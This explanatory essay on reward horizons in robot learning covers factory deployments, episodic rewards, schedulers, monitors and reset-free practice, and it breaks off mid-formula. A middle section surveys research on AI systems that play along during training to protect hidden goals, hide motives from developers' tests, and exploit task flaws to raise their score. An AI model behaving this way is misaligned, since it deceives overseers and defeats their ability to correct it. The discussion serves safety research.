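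Xiaomi's success rate rose in four months from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to company figures in TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). At one cycle every 76 seconds, failures would have fallen from between four and five an hour to about one. On the tablet line, Yicai Global reports a success rate of 99.99% over more than 17,000 tablets, with the robots working from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) seems to describe the same run, but it contradicts those hours by describing the work as continuous, day and night. It also reports 100% success at telling good tablets from bad ones. Agility Robotics announced in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) that its humanoid had reached that total in a warehouse, but gave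 neither a cycle length nor a failure rate.

The Neuromeka arms soldered 324 joints on 108 motors, and two of the joints failed. In both cases, the cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent and then snapped in. The success detector registered a full insertion while the cable was still vibrating and ended the attempt, but the cable came to rest only partly inserted. A worker found the faults during routine inspection, and each took about 47 seconds to repair. A short cycle gives designers a result that can be checked, but the end-of-cycle check can still be wrong. The success rate also depends on whether joints or motors are counted: 99.4% of joints were good, but if the two faults were on different motors, about one motor in 54 needed repair.

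The comparison between the robot and a worker also depends on how the robot's time is measured. Kim and colleagues' figure of 159 seconds per motor leaves out time the arms spent slowed or stopped for people nearby. Dividing the whole run of 5 hours 10 minutes by 108 motors gives 172 seconds. An experienced worker takes 141 seconds per motor but has a ten-minute break every hour, and so finishes about 170 motors in eight hours. In the same time, the robot would finish 181 at 159 seconds each and 167 at 172 seconds each.

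### What a reward for one cycle leaves out

Amin and colleagues defined the reward over a single attempt. The robot receives −1 at every control step, then 0 at the end if it has succeeded or a large penalty if it has failed. The arms act 50 times a second, so each second subtracts 50 from the total. The method does not discount later rewards, so the final result counts in full even in the first minute of work on a box, but the total includes nothing after the attempt ends.

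Box throughput doubled after two rounds of practice and retraining. In a simpler task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90% and the second mainly made the robot faster. But people reset the scene between attempts, so the robot wasn't penalized for leaving a mess.

Suppose nobody resets the packer's station. This is realistic, since Kahn reports that one of Nomagic's customers now runs its warehouse robots on their own through nights and Sundays. The packer can use a hasty method, which closes a carton in 40 seconds but leaves a mess that adds 20 seconds to the next cycle, or a tidy method, which takes 45 seconds and leaves the station clear.

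| | Hasty | Tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the carton, from a clear station | 40 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Extra time in the next cycle | 20 seconds | 0 |
| Steady pace | 60 seconds per carton | 45 seconds per carton |
| Cartons in eight hours | 480 | 640 |

A learning rule that scores each method by the length of its own cycle will favour the hasty method by five seconds. This holds even when the arm starts from a mess, where the hasty method takes 60 seconds and the tidy one 65. Each update shortens the current cycle, but the combined effect is that the robot packs a quarter fewer cartons. A reward for cartons per shift favours the tidy method. It doesn't reward a clear station directly, but a clear station lets the arm close more cartons, so the arm has a mild instrumental incentive to keep its workspace tidy.

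Engineers who compare the two methods can make the same mistake. If someone clears the station before every trial, the hasty method averages 40 seconds per cycle and the tidy one 45, so the engineers choose the hasty one. If they instead run each method for a day, the hasty method averages 60 seconds and the tidy one still averages 45, so they choose the tidy one.

If the packing robot earns +1 for each carton and the code keeps counting rewards after a carton is closed, the tidy method earns more once the effective horizon exceeds about 38 seconds, far less than a whole shift. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, a discount factor of 0.999 falls just short of that horizon, and 0.9999 is more than enough.

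Designers can also keep the reward within one cycle and move the point where the cycle ends. If a carton counts as finished only when the station is clear, and clearing it takes 20 seconds, the hasty method takes 60 seconds in its own cycle and earns less reward than the alternative. The Neuromeka robot does something similar by cleaning its soldering tip as part of the work on every motor. A dirty tip could spoil later joints, but no learned part of the system has to predict that.

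This boundary is easy to draw in the wrong place. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* describes Siemens tests in which the arm picked up more than one bag in 23% of failed attempts, and a bag sometimes landed outside the box. At an unattended station, a stray bag would still be there when the next cycle began.

### Who looks after the shift?

The owner of a packing robot cares about several things that can't be measured from a single carton, such as output per shift, wear, battery charge and time lost to stoppages. Manufacturers often combine some of them into one number, the share of scheduled time that a machine spends making good products at full speed. A packing robot that runs for 90% of its shift, at 90% of full speed, with 96% of cartons good, scores about 78%. If designers used that number as a reward and credited each movement with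 its effect on it, they would extend the robot's horizon to a whole shift. They can often leave managing performance over the shift to a scheduler instead, a program outside the learned policy that decides what the robot does next.

Battery charge is the easiest of these to handle outside the learned policy. A rule such as "finish the carton, then recharge if the battery is below 20%" needs no learning, and the policy that packs cartons can ignore power. Fleet software of this general kind already exists. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement* describes humanoids that carry totes from mobile robots to conveyors while a separate program, Agility Arc, coordinates the work.

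Stoppages are harder because someone has to anticipate them. The Neuromeka run stopped three times, once when solder jammed in the feeder and twice when a worker forgot to load cables. Kim and colleagues later added detectors and recovery rules for eight kinds of trouble, including a missing cable and a failed lamp, without retraining the learned controllers. In staged tests, the detectors caught 78% of soldering failures and at least 96.7% of cases for each of the other seven kinds. People still inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

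A monitor can also track performance over many cycles. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends one that tracks the success rate over the last 100 cycles, gives a warning when the rate falls by 5% and treats a fall of 10% as critical. For a robot that packs a carton every 45 seconds, 100 cycles take 75 minutes. The monitor can alert an engineer to a slow decline that can't be seen in any single carton, and the policy is not rewarded for a good reading.

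Wear depends on how the arm moves, so a scheduler can do less about it. It can book maintenance but can't make the arm press more gently. Engineers can discourage wear with a small, immediate penalty for force or jerky motion, so the policy doesn't have to predict a joint failure six months away. They can also improve the machine. The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure on Figure's robot at BMW, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

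The Neuromeka scheduler is a finite state machine, a fixed list of stages with rules for moving between them. It calls a learned controller to insert a cable, waits for the success signal and moves to the next stage. Each learned controller therefore handles a piece of work even shorter than a cycle, with a limit of 20 seconds in separate tests. The controllers learned from less than 20 minutes of demonstrations and other recorded data per task, and they receive no reward for output. If they were rewarded for shift output, every slowdown or stop for people nearby would reduce their reward. These pauses added an estimated 9% to production time.

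Kim and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning on the real robot for inserting cables and positioning the soldering iron. The training often settled on poor methods, needed a lot of human help and risked damaging the iron's tip. AgiBot, however, says it has used reinforcement learning in a pilot on an active production line (The Robot Report, *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system*, 2025).

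A scheduler can't solve the packer's problem without a change in the policy. If it detects each mess and calls a 20-second clearing routine, the arm still takes 60 seconds per carton and packs 480 in a shift. To reach 640, the arm has to learn the tidy method, either from human demonstrations or from a reward that includes the time spent clearing up. Neither kind of training has to cover more than one cycle.

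Output per shift also depends on more than one station. Kim and colleagues estimate that automating the soldering raises throughput at that stage by 81% to 99%, because one worker no longer has to do three jobs in turn. They estimate a gain of about 5% for the whole manufacturing process. If a policy were rewarded for the factory's output, its reward would mostly depend on what other people and machines do, which is a practical reason to reward it for its own part.

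Some schedulers are less predictable than a fixed list of stages. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a controller that watches a robot's attempts and chooses when to retrain the robot's policy. The attempts lasted at most 40, 60 or 90 seconds, depending on the task. On the 60-second task, the controller started training after 30 attempts, and success in later tests rose from 35% to 70%. Each attempt on that task ends within a minute, but the controller's choices concern future attempts, so anyone looking for a long-lasting objective in such a system would have to examine the controller as well as the policy.

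### Work without clean cycles

Robots have begun household work with laundry folding, which looks a lot like factory work. Weave, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has robots that fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold isn't presentable. The companies say that including Weave's own data in the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. Each garment is a separate task, in which the robot picks it up, folds it and puts it on a stack. Amin and colleagues could therefore set a limit of 200 seconds for a T-shirt and 500 for more varied items, and count a success when the item lay folded on the stack.

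Keeping a kitchen in order doesn't divide into repeated cycles the way factory work does. One job interrupts another, and a pan left to soak may count as work in progress or as mess, depending on whom you ask. Unfinished work carries over to the next day. Designers could divide the work into pieces, such as loading the dishwasher, and let a scheduler choose among them. Kim and colleagues warn that their method assumes work can be divided this way, and that tasks that are hard to split may need much more data. Designers could instead score a longer period, using the state of the kitchen each evening or the family's rating at the end of the month. If the learning rule credits earlier actions for that score, the robot's horizon grows to a day or a month.

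In care, even a task with a clear end can have its most important effects much later. A robot that helps someone get dressed is finished when the clothes are on, and the fastest way is to do everything itself. Over several months, though, the person may lose the ability to dress without help. This resembles the packer's choice between haste and tidiness, except that the harm is to a person and may take a year to appear. The designers could use a longer-term measure, such as rewarding the robot when its client calls for help less often, but that score would rise whether the client was coping better or had given up asking. A human carer could instead judge each visit as it happens, as in MONA, but would have to recognise which kinds of help will do the client good later.

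## Can a robot trained one task at a time still learn to act across tasks?

If a robot's reward covers one carton at a time, training shouldn't favour actions that make the next carton easier. Designers may want this because a robot that gives up reward now to get more later might also learn to influence whatever determines its later reward. But the learning rule, or the way engineers choose among trained policies, can still favour actions that help with the next carton. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out when this happens. They tested simple programs in toy problems, not robots.

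### A choice that costs reward now

In the main test, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Cooperating costs it something now and helps it one step later. For the packing robot, cooperating would mean leaving the station tidy, and defecting would mean leaving a mess. The rewards are:

| | Leaves a mess now | Tidies now |
|---|---|---|
| Left a mess last time | −0.5 | −1 |
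| Tidied last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Tidying lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always tidies averages 0 per step, and one that never tidies averages −0.5. But the discount factor was 0, so training was supposed to count only the present reward, and a learner passed the test if it didn't tidy.

Krueger and colleagues first used REINFORCE on a policy with a single adjustable number. These learners almost never came to tidy. If p is the probability of tidying and a higher θ means a higher p, the average update is

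Δθ = α p(1 − p)(R_tidy − R_mess)

Tidying earns 0.5 less than not tidying in both rows of the table, so the update always makes tidying less likely. A station that was already tidy adds 1 to both rewards, which leaves the difference unchanged. Carlsmith wonders whether a learner could still get credit for starting in a good situation if the rule compares each reward with the reward the learner expected. In this simple case it gets no such credit on average, because the same expected reward is subtracted from both alternatives.

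### Copying the best learners

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes their learning rates. The learners still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, but in large populations with short intervals they often learned to tidy.

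One reason is that an outer loop can compare results over a longer period than the updates do. But tidying also appeared when the loop copied learners after every step based only on their latest reward. A learner that tidies now probably also tidied just before, which tends to raise its latest reward.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all tidy and earn 0. One switches to leaving a mess and earns 0.5, so the loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 0.5, but the original starts from its own mess and earns −0.5. If we follow the rules one step further, both earn −0.5, and the loop begins to replace them with learners that tidy.

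To isolate the effect of the longer interval, the researchers replaced the copying with a second REINFORCE rule that scored learners on their total reward over each interval. Tidying now appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

A similar pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to guess two numbers that each averaged zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step. Ordinary training produced guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced guesses above 0.5.

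In a third experiment, 20 learners recommended news articles to simulated readers, whose interests shifted toward whatever they saw. Copying the most accurate learners improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. When compared at the same accuracy, copying caused more change than not copying only above 60% accuracy. A check on an early policy could therefore miss a problem that emerges once the policy improves.

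### Q-learning without an outer loop

*Non-myopia stories* collects reasons a system might come to optimize for more than its current episode. One commenter on it said nobody had shown this happening without an outer loop, and another pointed to Krueger and colleagues' experiment with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The researchers set the discount factor to 0 and made 10% of choices at random.

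In 10 of 30 runs, the learner tidied most of the time. The effect persisted in runs extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The learner couldn't observe its previous choice, so it kept one average reward for each action. During a tidy streak, an occasional mess earned 0.5, which raised the average for messes until the learner switched to making them. Repeated messes then earned −0.5 each, so that average fell and the learner went back to tidying. Both averages hovered around −0.07.

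This result appeared only when the researchers gave each learner one invented memory of a mess that had earned −0.5 and started it at a tidy station. Otherwise, every learner settled on leaving a mess. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect is possible but doesn't show much about how common it is. In *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?*, an online discussion, one participant says that most algorithms in use roughly maximise the reward for each episode and don't optimise across episodes.

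A learner that could see the station's condition would average the two rows of the table separately, and leaving a mess is better by 0.5 in both. So a packing robot whose camera shows only the carton is more prone to this effect than one that can see the whole bench. Farquhar and colleagues also rely on a discount factor of 0 in MONA, but the Q-learning runs suggest that this setting may not prevent the effect with every learning rule.

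### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among several copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, learner i works at time t in copy number

(i + t) mod N

so each learner moves to the next copy after every step, and the last copy leads back to the first. A learner that tidies now leaves the benefit to a rival, which makes the rival more likely to be copied. Swapping reduced tidying to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with 10 learners and copying after every step it still reached 20%. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping settled on mostly tidying. Swapping failed in the news experiment, however, where the readerships had drifted apart and each needed different recommendations.

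A packing firm could swap policies between stations without moving any robots. Suppose one policy closes cartons hastily and another tidily. When each keeps its own station, the hasty policy averages 60 seconds per carton and the tidy one 45. If they swap stations after every carton, the hasty policy always starts at a clear station and takes 40 seconds, while the tidy one always starts at a messy station and takes 65. Engineers who relied on the times measured with swapping would install the hasty policy everywhere and get 60 seconds per carton instead of 45.

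So context swapping can hide a benefit that the owner wants. It makes more sense against unwanted effects, such as a policy gradually making the people who label its attempts more lenient.

### How the same leaks could arise in robots

The first counterpart in a robot is a workspace that carries over from one task to the next, like the pile of bags at Erlangen. That a policy trained on single attempts would learn to leave a better pile is an inference from the toy tests. (Some developers reward robots for restoring their workspace, which makes the effect deliberate.)

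The second is memory that persists between tasks. LocoFormer is an observed case. Its walking improved from one attempt to the next while its weights stayed fixed, but its developers had deliberately trained it to improve this way.

A packing robot could keep such a memory even if each reward covered only one carton. Training would favour using what the robot had stored from the last carton to help with the present one. It would favour *storing* something useful for the next carton only if the training code traced the later result back through the memory to the earlier step. Carlsmith describes a similar effect in language models, where training to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) also shapes the model's computation to help with later tokens. Anyone who treated each prediction as an episode would therefore underestimate how far ahead the training reaches.

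The third counterpart is engineers who keep the policy with the best weekly figures. The Siemens team did select policies, requiring each one to reach a minimum success rate before moving on. *Non-myopia stories* treats this kind of tuning as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter. Choosing the best of eight policies every week supplies at most 3 bits of information a week, or 156 a year, while a large robot policy has billions of weights. That could be enough to preserve a tidy habit that one version already has, but probably not to build an elaborate plan from scratch.

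*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) takes up the 2020 argument and adds another leak, in systems that recommend videos or articles. Such a system may simply choose the item with the highest predicted long-term result:

π(s) = argmax_a Q̂(s, a)

where Q̂ is the prediction for action a in situation s. It makes one choice at a time and plans nothing. But if its developers keep retraining the prediction on new results, then under mild assumptions the whole process amounts to reinforcement learning over the longest period that the prediction covers. A packing robot that chose each movement by its predicted effect on the shift's output, with nightly retraining, could in this way acquire a horizon of a whole shift. The paper notes that good predictions of this sort are hard to get, and that researchers have yet to study how strong the effect is in practice.

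Even where a leak changes behaviour, the robot may have learned only a habit. One reader of *Non-myopia stories* argues that selection of this kind produces behaviour similar to whatever earned reward in the past, and that the robot needn't predict future reward to behave this way. Another replies that selection should favour a planner because it can adjust before a loss occurs. At a packing station that changes little from day to day, a planner would have little advantage over a robot with a good habit.

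### Carlsmith's two routes to longer goals

Carlsmith is concerned with goals that extend past the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pushes a system to care about results. These goals don't require a leak, and he describes two ways they might arise in an advanced system.

On the first route, a long-lasting goal appears because it works as well as a short one during training. An arm whose goal is flat lids in general will move identically to one whose goal covers only the present lid if training never offers them a second lid. *Non-myopia stories* adds that the longer goal may be simpler to learn, since "maximize stamps indefinitely" doesn't need an end time. Carlsmith similarly suggests that a system given five minutes to solve a maths problem might still have the goal of getting it solved once the time is up.

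As in Carlsmith's example of the gold coins, training works against the longer goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward in the present episode. If the system spent its five minutes writing a letter that urged the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly. Engineers can create such conflicts deliberately. They could put a second carton with an open lid beside the first, and penalise the arm if it neglected the first to close the second. Carlsmith expects this to work best before a system understands its training, because afterwards it might recognise the test and do what earns reward.

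The second route depends on that understanding. Suppose a system collects stamps and wants only blue ones, but training rewards it for collecting any colour. If it cares only about today, it goes after blue stamps and training corrects it. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it may collect every colour during training so that training doesn't change its preference. The longer-term goal then earns more reward, so training might make the system's goal longer-term.

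Carlsmith doubts that training could easily find this route. Training changes the weights in small steps, and each step has to improve the reward, but a *slightly* longer-term goal might give a system no reason to hide anything. He compares this to making tiny changes in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, in the hope of making him care about the distant future. He doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about systems with many adjustable parts are unreliable.

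Carlsmith thinks training on longer episodes, such as month-long ones, would make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, partly because the system would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this intuition "very hazy". But training still penalizes the system for giving up reward within the episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year.

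### How much must a robot know about its training?

On the first route, a goal can form in a system that knows nothing about training. But the system has a reason to perform well to protect that goal from training only if it knows that updates could change the goal. The second route requires this knowledge from the start. Carlsmith calls it situational awareness and divides it into general facts about the world, including how training works, and facts about the system's own place in that world.

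Carlsmith expects a capable robot butler to have much of the second kind by default. It would need to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, and what its abilities are so that it can judge which tasks to accept. A packing arm has a little of this knowledge because its policy receives the positions of its joints, but those readings don't show that a computer changes its weights at night. Even a vision-language-action model that had learned general facts about machine learning in pretraining would have to connect them to itself. He thinks a system might start behaving strategically without knowing many details, such as which company trains it.

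### Reward for one episode or for all of them?

A related debate in 2026 concerns systems that pursue reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward for a single action from those that seek it for a whole episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds systems that want to be deployed whether or not they earn reward. A system might also seek reward for every copy that shares its weights, including copies in later episodes. In a fleet of 96 robots with one policy, such a robot would seek reward for all 96.

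Suppose two packing arms with the same weights work side by side, and each earns reward only for its own cartons. If one spends five seconds clearing the other's bench, it closes fewer cartons, and the next update makes helping less likely. Redwood Research (2026) argues that training would remove cooperation between episodes in this way, because a system that cooperates gives up some reward in its current episode. Copies that learn on the job often share a workspace or a project, so they have many chances to give up reward by helping each other. If this argument is right, online training favours systems whose goals don't extend beyond the current episode.

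That conclusion depends on how the training works. If the copies train in separate simulations, they cannot help each other, so a wider concern for reward does not lower the reward each one earns. If both arms earn reward for their joint output, helping raises an arm's own reward within the episode. The conclusion also depends on updates behaving as REINFORCE did in the 2020 test, where cooperation disappeared under REINFORCE but sometimes survived under Q-learning and population-based training. A firm that updates each arm on its own cartons every night but keeps the version with the best fleet output every month would be applying pressure both against and for helping.

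A more capable system might also stop helping while training could penalise the help, then start again later. To do this, it would have to understand the updates and plan around them. The two motives differ only in whose reward counts, so a small change in the weights could turn the wider motive into the narrower one before the system learned to hide it. But developers' tests could remove systems that care only about the current episode and miss those that care about later ones. The first kind gains nothing from being deployed, so it has no reason to hide its motives from a test, while the second kind does have a reason.

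There is some evidence that language models seek reward. Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026) that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their tasks because doing so raises their score. Those models can read about how people score them, whereas a packing policy need not receive any information about its reward. If the debate comes to apply to packing robots, it may apply first to a language model that assigns work to the arms, because such a model could read the output figures and might know that its developers retrain it on them.

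## What do robots learn when nobody resets their workspace?

When nobody resets a robot's workspace, each attempt starts from whatever the last one left behind. The packing arm might start with a clear bench, a spilled bag, or an item on the floor out of reach. A learning rule that counts later rewards can favour upkeep, meaning anything that keeps the workspace fit for the next attempt, just as a reward for cartons per shift favours the tidy way of closing them. Engineers can also reward upkeep directly, and most robots that practise without resets learn it that way.

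### What a reset costs

A simulator can reset a scene without a person's help, so researchers use many resets. In *CRONOS*, a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 2.9 million steps. With a reset after every 80-step attempt, that comes to about 36,000 resets. On a real arm, a person usually has to do each one. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) put the time for each reset their small arm requested at 8.8 seconds. At that rate, 36,000 resets would take almost 90 hours, and the person would also have to wait nearby between them. Even in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which used 96 robots, people reset the scenes.

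An arm can at least return itself to its home pose. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm used one policy to put a cube in a tray and another to take it out. The first policy failed all five times it started where the previous attempt had ended, because all its demonstrations began at the home pose. Sending the arm home first fixed this. In CRONOS, the same step raised the SpatialVLA model's success rate by 25 percentage points when scene resets came every four tasks. But going home and checking results took Telrandhe and Sharma's arm about a quarter of its 51 minutes of operation.

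### A fast grasp and a careful one

Suppose the packer practises with a single item and can pick it up in two ways. The fast grasp succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise knocks the item off the bench, where the packer can't reach it. The careful grasp succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the item within reach when it fails. Each success gives a reward of 1. If a person puts the item back after every attempt, the fast grasp is better, because it averages 0.9 per attempt and the careful grasp averages 0.8.

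Without resets, losing the item ends all later rewards. Let γ be the discount factor per attempt and V the value of always using the same grasp. The fast grasp earns 1 and allows another attempt 90% of the time, so

V = 0.9(1 + γV), which gives V = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9γ)

The careful grasp earns 0.8 on average and always allows another attempt:

V = 0.8 + γV, which gives V = 0.8 / (1 − γ)

The two are equal when γ is 5/9, or about 0.56. Above that, the careful grasp wins.

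| γ per attempt | Value of the fast grasp | Value of the careful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 8.00 |
| 0.99 | 8.26 | 80.00 |

The value of the fast grasp never exceeds 9, the average number of successes before the item is lost, no matter how long the learning rule's time horizon is.

If an attempt takes 20 seconds at 30 steps a second, a discount of 0.999 per step compounds to 0.55 over the attempt, and the fast grasp scores slightly higher than the careful one. With a discount of 0.9999 per step, the figure is 0.94, and the careful grasp scores much higher.

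This reward has no term for keeping the item. The careful grasp is better only because later rewards depend on having something to pick up, so this is emergent upkeep. If engineers rewarded the arm separately for keeping the item on the bench, the upkeep would be designed. The arm might move identically in both cases, but emergent upkeep, unlike designed upkeep, isn't limited to what the engineers thought of. It can extend to anything that affects later rewards.

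A real learner might never discover the careful grasp, though, because the accident from which it would learn caution also removes the item it needs for practice. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that a learner can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has reached that state, or a similar one, and had a manual reset. Emergent upkeep may therefore depend on people rescuing the robot several times, or on a fleet in which the arms learn from one another's accidents.

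### Policies that undo their own work

Leave No Trace, which Eysenbach and colleagues tested only in simulation, trains a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to restore the scene. Each has its own reward. When the task is to push a puck to a target, for example, the reset policy earns more the closer it brings the puck to its starting point. The method works as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes a movement.
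2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well that policy could restore the scene afterward. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is the chance of success.
3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot skips the movement and the reset policy takes over.
4. Otherwise, the forward policy carries on until its time runs out, and then the reset policy takes its turn.
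5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the scene.

In one small grid world, two goals earned the same reward, but the agent could never leave one of them. The forward policy favored neither goal, and the reset policy kept the agent away from the one it couldn't leave. In another grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. On the puck task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward.

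Eysenbach and colleagues also tried leaving out the reset policy. A simulated robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and it received a reward of 1 for each step that the ball was in the cup. Without a reset policy, once the robot had caught the ball, it held it in the cup and kept collecting the maximum reward. It therefore got no more practice at catching, and it failed when the ball started below the cup. When a reset policy took the ball out again, the forward policy learned to catch it. A packing robot rewarded for every moment that a closed carton stood on its bench would likewise have a reason to leave the carton there and never start another. In both cases the robot is rewarded directly for preserving the finished state, so there is no need to suppose that it has acquired a goal of its own.

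In 2023, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Self-Improving Robots*, applied the do-and-undo idea to a real Franka arm, a model common in research. Their method, MEDAL++, starts with 50 human demonstrations of each task and 50 of undoing it. The undoing policy doesn't aim for one exact starting state. Instead, a classifier gives each camera image a score C between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the demonstrations before the task was finished, and the policy earns

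reward = −log(1 − C)

The reward is about 0.1 for an image that scores 0.1 and about 2.3 for one that scores 0.9. The policy therefore gets the most reward by returning the scene to states that the human demonstrators passed through, which gives the forward policy a mixture of easy and hard starts.

The arm practised each task for 30 hours, taking about 300,000 steps. After the first half hour, people reset the scene about once an hour on average, and sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. Ordinary training typically resets every 200 to 1,000 steps, so it would have needed 300 to 1,500 resets for the same number of steps.

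| Task | Success after copying demonstrations | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube from familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube from unfamiliar positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a peg | 4% | 52% |

These figures are for the best saved version of each policy, so they may slightly overstate performance. The gain from unfamiliar positions is still large, which makes sense because practice without resets leaves the cube in places the demonstrations never covered.

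### Tasks that reset one another

A robot learning several tasks may not need a separate reset policy. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-fingered hand on an arm to turn an object in its palm. The hand often dropped the object, so the researchers also trained it to move the object to the middle of the table, pick it up and flip it into the palm. Each task had its own policy and reward. At regular intervals, the system used a chart written by the researchers to select the next task based on the current state of the scene. After a drop, for example, the next task was moving the object to the middle of the table.

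The hand trained for about 60 hours without human intervention and reached a success rate of about 70% at turning the object. A second set of tasks, which ended with inserting a pipe into a fitting on the wall, took about 25 hours and reached over 60%. No policy needed a reward for the next task. The recentring policy was rewarded for recentring the object, and the order of tasks in the chart made that useful to the other policies.

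*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system in which a robot practises eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose AI model, identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. FIND then favours tasks with low recent success, giving each a weight of 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts (with a small minimum). If two tasks are possible and their success rates are 90% and 40%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot practises the weaker task 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra also judges whether each attempt succeeded by comparing images from before and after it.

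Over five training runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to human assessors. In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to restore the scene 30 times, which averages to about once every 15 attempts, or every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without an interruption was 48 minutes.

Other methods change where practice starts, when the robot switches between the task and resetting, or which situations it practices. In another experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg by starting with the peg in its hole, pulling it out a little and putting it back. As it improved, it started from farther away. VaPRL (2021) builds a similar curriculum of starting states for tasks in general, and Telrandhe and Sharma note that it reduced human interventions in simulation. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik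 and Venkataraman, 2026) describes two more methods. RISC (2024) uses learned confidence scores to decide when to switch between doing the task and resetting. MoReFree (2025) uses a learned world model to focus practice on situations that matter for the task.

Nearly all of this upkeep is designed.

| System | What keeps the workspace usable | Kind of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Leave No Trace | A reset policy earns reward for restoring the start, and its estimates can block movements | Designed |
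| MEDAL++ | A second policy earns reward for returning to scenes like those in the demonstrations | Designed |
| The hand trained by Gupta and colleagues | Recentring and picking up have their own rewards, and a written chart selects them | Designed |
| VaPRL | The algorithm chooses useful starting states | Designed |
| RISC | The algorithm decides when to switch to resetting | Designed |
| FIND | Engineers supply tasks that reverse one another | Designed, through the list of tasks |
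| MoReFree | A world model directs practice toward relevant situations | Designed, though some avoidance may emerge |
| CRONOS with infrequent resets | Rewards from later tasks count in the training objective | Could emerge |

### Does upkeep emerge without a reward of its own?

CRONOS gives upkeep the best chance of emerging, because its training objective sums rewards across tasks. Each scene has two objects and two places to put them. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 80 steps later, at the same point in the next task, keeps about 45% of its weight. If the code keeps counting rewards across task changes, as the formula does, a policy has a real incentive to leave objects where it can reach them.

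The policies did not learn to work well without frequent resets. With a reset after every task, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached 65% success. Their success rates fell to 37% and 25%, respectively, with a reset every four tasks, and to 0% and 2% with a reset every 32. Objects spread out after each reset and eventually left the arm's reach, after which no movement could earn a reward.

Wu and colleagues also tried designed upkeep, by training SpatialVLA to move the last object back to a usable part of the table. This did no better than occasional resets. The model found the extra task as hard to learn as the original ones, and it could still lose an object while practising it. Resetting the scene whenever an object fell off or went out of reach worked much better, and raised success from 14% to 64%. (The check for this used the simulator's own record of where everything was, so a real robot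 would need a reliable camera-based version.)

Policies trained with a reset every four tasks did better when they had to do four tasks in a row. Trained this way, OpenVLA succeeded at the second task 40% of the time, compared with 26% when it was trained with a reset after every task. For SpatialVLA, the figures were 33% and 18%. The policies might have learned to leave better scenes behind, which would be emergent upkeep, or to cope better with bad ones. Wu and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the same policies also did better on single tasks that began with crowded objects. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having each policy finish a task and a third policy attempt the next one. If the third policy did better after the policies trained with fewer resets, those policies must have left better scenes.

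Shaik and Venkataraman studied what happens as mistakes become harder to undo. In one of their simulations, a Franka arm pushed an object on a table, and the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge in steps. The share of trials that ended with the object lost for good rose from 10% to 95% for a learner without resets, but stayed at zero for one with regular resets. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but none were lost for good, so the problem was irreversibility rather than the difficulty of pushing.

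If the chance of a permanent loss is ε on each attempt, the chance of getting through n attempts is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

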